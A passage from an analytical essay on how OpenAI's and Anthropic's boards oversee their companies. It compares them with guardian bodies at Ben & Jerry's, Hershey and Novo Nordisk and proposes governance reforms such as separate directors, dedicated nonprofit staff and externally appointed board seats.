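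OpenAI's directors also have a stricter legal duty than Anthropic's trustees. They must ignore profit on safety matters, while the trustees never have to, because the trust's purposes include stockholders' financial interests. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened a promise to pause work on dangerous models, saying it would no longer pause if a competitor had released a comparable one. The trustees did not prevent this. They may have agreed that pausing alone would achieve little, but the episode fits the usual criticism that guardians do too little.

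### Five groups of guardians

| Guardians | Who picks them | Who can remove them | Financial interest | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directors of OpenAI's nonprofit | The directors themselves | Their fellow directors, or a court | The nonprofit owns about 22.5% of the company | Model releases, a sale of the company, a change of mission |
| Anthropic's trustees | The trustees themselves | Founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz | None | Board decisions, through the four directors they elect |
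| Ben & Jerry's independent directors, 2000–2025 | The independent directors themselves | A majority of them, until the new owner imposed term limits | No ownership stake | Uses of the brand that damaged its integrity |
| Hershey's trustees | The trustees themselves | A court | The school depends on Hershey's profits | Almost any shareholder decision, including a sale |
| The Novo Nordisk Foundation's board | Mostly the board itself | Its own members, or Danish regulators | Its grants depend on the company's profits | A takeover or an unwelcome change of directors |

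OpenAI is unusual in that its guardians have stronger direct powers over safety than Anthropic's, but their charity loses money when they use them. The attorneys general could insist on these powers because OpenAI was founded as a charity. The charity's financial stake comes from the terms of the 2025 recapitalization, so neither OpenAI's nonprofit founding nor the idea of guardians made it unavoidable.

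### A majority of separate directors

The nonprofit could require most of its directors to stay off the company's board. Only two of its eleven directors are off that board now, so four more would have to give up their company seats to make a majority of six. The nonprofit could then appoint their replacements, and none of these steps would require investors' consent.

Six separate directors could replace a company director without needing the votes of that director's colleagues. They would also give a second opinion on decisions the company's board had already made. The change would be less useful if the present directors picked only friends for the separate seats or voted out anyone who became troublesome.

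It could also make the company's board more commercial. Fried and Reiter suggest that company directors with no role at the nonprofit may feel less attached to the mission. On matters other than safety, they could lawfully give profit more weight than the current directors do. The separate majority would have to watch for this and be willing to replace them.

### The nonprofit's own staff and lawyers

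Hiring people to help the nonprofit supervise the company would be the easiest change, and probably the most useful in the short run. Fifty employees at an illustrative $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, or 5% of the $1 billion the nonprofit planned to spend in the year from March 2026.

Such a staff could have helped in both failures that Fried and Reiter describe. Ben & Jerry's directors may not have understood the limits of their power, and independent lawyers could have warned them that Unilever might transfer the Israeli business. In 2023, investigators working for OpenAI's board could have interviewed the people named in Sutskever's memo before the directors voted.

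The company must already lend the nonprofit staff when it reasonably needs them, but borrowed engineers would be examining their own managers' work. The nonprofit's employees should therefore report only to its directors and receive no stock in the company. This could make hiring difficult, because AI researchers can earn very large sums in stock elsewhere. Good staff also can't make directors act on their findings, though they would make it harder for directors to claim later that they hadn't been told.

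### An outside body to appoint directors

Even with separate directors and a larger staff, the nonprofit's board would still choose its own members. If an outside body had the right to appoint and remove some of them, those directors would come closer to having a principal to answer to.

Finding a suitable body is difficult. Attorneys general already have authority over the nonprofit, but each answers to the voters of one state, and the Hershey case shows how local politics can affect a charity's decisions. A national government might use its seats to gain control of a strategic technology. Scientific academies know more about AI and depend less on elections, but they have no better claim than the present directors to speak for humanity. A new trust like Anthropic's would raise the same problem, because someone would have to choose its trustees.

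OpenAI could limit these risks by starting with three of the eleven board seats, each filled by a different institution, such as a scientific academy, an international health organization or a consumer group. Only the institution that appointed a director could remove that director before the term ended. No single institution could control the board, but the three directors could demand information and publish their disagreements. Together with Kolter and Christiano, they would need one more vote for a majority.

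The current directors would have to give up some of their own power to make this change. The attorneys general could encourage it, but the October 2025 agreements do not require it, and a court would be unlikely to impose it unless the directors had breached their duties.
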